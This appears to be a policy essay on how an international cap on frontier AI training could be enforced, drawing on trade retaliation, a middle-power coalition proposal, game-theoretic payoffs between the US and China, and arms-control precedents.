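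Nineteen states together are much larger than Brazil, and WTO members have discussed letting states retaliate as a group. Brazil and Uruguay proposed collective retaliation in the 1960s, and Mexico suggested in 2002 that a country too small to use its right to retaliate could sell it to another. Members never adopted either idea. An AI agreement could include collective retaliation from the start by letting every party respond to a breach, targeting the industries where retaliation would hurt the violator's government most.

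Enforcement can work even when power is unequal. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace, 2010) studied a public goods game in which one player's punishment did more damage than another's. These groups cooperated about as well, and earned about as much, as groups with the same average power divided equally among members. The stronger players contributed about as much to the common pot as the weaker ones, but they punished more and earned more.

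The weak players in that game could still fine the strong ones, who could not retaliate. Antigua, by contrast, could hardly harm the American economy, and any state that punishes a great power has to expect retaliation. The result is more relevant to a coalition whose weaker members act together, since their combined punishment might approach what a strong member could impose.

### A coalition of middle powers

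In late 2025, researchers at the AI company Conjecture published a plan for middle powers to stop any country, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. Members would accept inspections and limits much like those in the MIRI draft treaty. They would ban exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the system and restrict imports of AI services from those countries.

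Under the plan, members would increase penalties on a country outside the agreement as its research became more dangerous. They would start with tighter export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. All members would take each step together, so that the target would have to spread its retaliation across the whole group. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

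The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The EU and India together would just about meet both conditions. Rich democracies without India would easily meet the GDP condition but fall far short of the population condition. The threshold can be reached without either superpower, and no member has to provoke one before the others have joined.

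A coalition of that size would be too small to force either superpower to comply. In the earlier trade example, a ban attracted new members only after the treaty covered at least 55 percent of the market. The Conjecture researchers expect the coalition to keep growing, because each new member adds to the disadvantages of staying out. They also think a superpower might eventually join to isolate its rival.

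Recent experience suggests that many middle powers would give way before then. According to *Economic Power, Industrial Readiness, and Deterrence* (Buehrer and Forman, 2026), most countries sought exemptions when the United States announced tariffs on imports from around the world in 2025, and China was almost alone in retaliating. The EU prepared counter-tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, suspended them, and accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports. The United States could likewise approach the members of an AI coalition one at a time, offering each chips, tariff cuts or protection in return for leaving early.

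Europeans were firmer in January 2026, when Trump threatened several countries with tariffs over Greenland. European leaders discussed bringing back the €93 billion in tariffs, the European Parliament froze its work on the trade deal, and Trump dropped the threat within days. Falling stock markets and a separate understanding with NATO may have influenced him as much as the European response. But governments seem to accept more risk when they think their territory or survival is at stake. The Conjecture plan depends on leaders seeing superintelligence as that kind of threat, and few do now.

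The harshest threats in the plan are the least believable. If members fully isolated the United States, the EU would lose its largest export market, and an attack on an American or Chinese data center could start a war with a nuclear power. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and members could not extend that right to cover a training run in a country that had never agreed. The Conjecture researchers warn that a superpower might accept enormous losses if it thought superintelligence was close. The plan is therefore most likely to work while governments still doubt that superintelligence is close, and with milder penalties that members would be willing to impose.

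### Each power as the other's enforcer

Even if smaller states cannot force the United States or China to comply, each might respect the cap for fear that the other would otherwise resume racing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China under which the great powers face few material penalties, so a violation would mainly damage the violator's reputation. Finke adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain. A state that expects AI to make it self-sufficient has less reason to care whether others will trade with it.

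Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that rational governments would not want to race in the first place. They start from what people who favor a race assume: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, a rival that learned of the project might attack it. The winner might also lose control of a system that could defeat the great powers' armies, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever commanded it could overpower their own country's institutions.

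The two scholars conclude that each power would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race. They call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Invented yearly payoffs for one power illustrate the difference.

| What happens | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the cap | 10 | 10 |
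| It races while the other keeps the cap | 8 | 15 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It keeps the cap while the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a government that is sure the other will comply also wants to comply, so nobody has to punish anyone. With these payoffs, a government that must choose without knowing the other's choice needs to be at least 60 percent confident that the other will comply. At exactly 60 percent, keeping the cap is worth 6 units (60 percent of 10), and so is racing (60 percent of 8 plus 40 percent of 3). Inspections can provide that confidence. Katzke and Futerman think inspections would work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy.

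That last point is doubtful for a cap on training, since companies sell the most capable models to ordinary customers. It is also doubtful that both governments see the payoffs as Katzke and Futerman do. A president who thinks the engineers will keep control, or who expects the new model to bring wealth and a moderate military lead, sees the payoffs in the right-hand column. The people who would control the system may also not mind having too much power at home.

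### How much enforcement a deep agreement needs

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states break treaties mostly because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the means to carry it out, or because conditions take time to change. They doubted the value of sanctions, which are expensive and do little about any of these causes. They preferred to make everyone's conduct visible, settle disputes about what the rules mean, and help states that are struggling to comply.

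In 1989 the Soviet Union, a superpower, gave way over a treaty violation even though no coalition had imposed sanctions for it. American intelligence had found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, at a site that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not permit. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites. The United States kept raising the matter and refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until it was settled. The Soviet Union wanted that treaty, and in 1989 its leaders admitted the breach. They later tore the radar down.

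Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied to the Chayeses in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement is more valuable, but each party also gains more by cheating, so the agreement needs a stronger punishment to hold.

Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a power that cheats gains 5 units in the first year (15 instead of 10). The other then resumes racing, and the cheater gets 3 units a year instead of 10. If the cheater gives each year 60 percent of the weight of the year before, those later losses are worth 10.5 units today, which is more than it gained. If a much stricter cap let a lone racer get 30 units in the first year, cheating would bring in 20 extra units, while the later losses would still be worth only 10.5. Other states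 would then need sanctions worth at least 9.5 units to make up the difference. Reciprocity could thus provide part of the deterrence, and the coalition's sanctions would not have to outweigh the whole value of the model.

This assumes that the two powers are equal once they resume racing. If the cheater's head start lets it earn 9 units a year during the race, cheating loses it only 1 unit a year, which has a present value of 1.5 units. Even the modest cap would then fail, because the cheater gains 5 units by cheating.

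### Who suffers when the race resumes

The threat to resume development is uneven because the United States currently leads. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China cheated, the United States could probably resume from a stronger position. If the United States cheated, China would resume from behind with fewer chips, and American officials might not fear that much.

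A new race also brings back the danger that led the states to sign the cap. The other eighteen states broke no rule and may not be able to compete, yet they would face the same risk of losing control of AI as the violator. The power that resumed racing in response would also lose, going from 10 units a year to 3 in the table. Its threat to respond is still believable, because it would get 0 by keeping the cap alone. But both powers would do better by returning to the cap as soon as possible, so the violator can expect early forgiveness, as in Barrett's model. It may also keep what it learned from the forbidden run.

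The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 ended with this kind of response. The United States declared in 2014 that Russia had broken the treaty by testing a banned missile. After five years of complaints and some sanctions, it withdrew in August 2019, partly because the treaty had never bound China. The withdrawal freed the United States to build its own missiles, but Russia kept its missile, and the European countries within range were no safer.

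A coalition could agree on a smaller response. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 let them build bigger warships if a country outside the treaty did so. In 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, they raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons instead of dropping it. An AI agreement could let the injured power train one model as large as the violator's, under inspection, and then restore the old cap for everyone. That would cancel much of the violator's lead without starting an open race, though the world would have two dangerous models instead of one.

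Leaving the agreement should also take time. Finke recommends four months' notice so that the other signatories can respond before they fall behind. Four months is roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data center took. This notice period is shorter than those in most of 86 earlier agreements, and much shorter than the 12 months in the MIRI draft. Each power would probably prefer a short notice period for itself and a long one for its rival.

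### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that in Washington in September they agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could let one government explain a suspicious training run before the other responded. The two sides planned their next exchange on AI for November.

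On November 19, Trump and Xi met for about an hour at a summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how that would work.

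Neither understanding limits how large a model either country may train, but they show that the two governments are willing to discuss AI while restricting each other's trade. Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the military understanding, and in the same interview called for American laboratories to keep their lead over China. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where, AsiaOne reports, they will probably have to decide what happens to the tariff truce. The two countries already use rare earths and chip controls as leverage in those talks. If they later signed a cap on model size, each would have to convince the other that it would not trade away the penalties for violations in exchange for soybeans or tariff cuts.

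### Punishing rivals and sparing friends

States that control chokepoints could also enforce an AI agreement too eagerly. A government that can cut off another country's chip supply may overreact to a rival's small breach and excuse an ally's large one. It could also use the agreement to keep competitors away from technology that its own companies sell.

Nuclear exports offer a precedent. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under heavy American pressure, allowed its members to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the time, Iran, which had joined, was under UN sanctions for its enrichment program. Iran had hidden activities it had promised to declare, and India had made no such promise, which was an argument for treating them differently. But other governments noticed that Washington also wanted India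 as a partner against China.

The enforcers of an AI agreement might gain far more. Forethought describes a future in which American companies develop superintelligence and the United States produces as much as 99 percent of the world's output. If Washington also decided who could buy chips, an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous race might help the United States win it. Governments that lost access to American models in June 2026, despite breaking no rule, already have reason to worry about this.

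Belfield would make the right to import advanced chips depend on certification by an International AI Agency, which would remove some of the suppliers' discretion over buyers. But Belfield also proposes a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models. China's main rivals would then be building the largest models while an agency they had helped to create decided who else could have chips. Belfield expects the allies to seek agreements with adversaries only at the end of that process, when there would be less left to negotiate.

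An AI agreement could borrow several protections from other institutions. Both the accuser and the accused could take no part in the ruling, as the syndic concerned does in Valencia. The agreement could fix the same penalty for the same breach in advance, and arbitrators could review its size, as they did when they allowed Antigua less than 1 percent of what it requested. Sanctions could expire after a few months unless the members voted to renew them. A state that made money from imposing a penalty, such as through tariffs, could pay the proceeds into a common fund.

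These rules are least likely to appeal to the states they are meant to restrain, the United States and China, because each would have to accept rulings it could not veto. The MIRI draft gives both of them a veto for this reason. Weaker states might have more success asking for a guaranteed supply of computing power. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of up to 90 tons of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, and a country that follows the nuclear rules can buy from it if its usual suppliers cut it off for political reasons. Stored AI chips would soon be out of date, so an AI agreement would instead need to reserve computing time in data centers in several countries. A state that had kept to the cap could then keep its hospitals and businesses running while it contested a cutoff.
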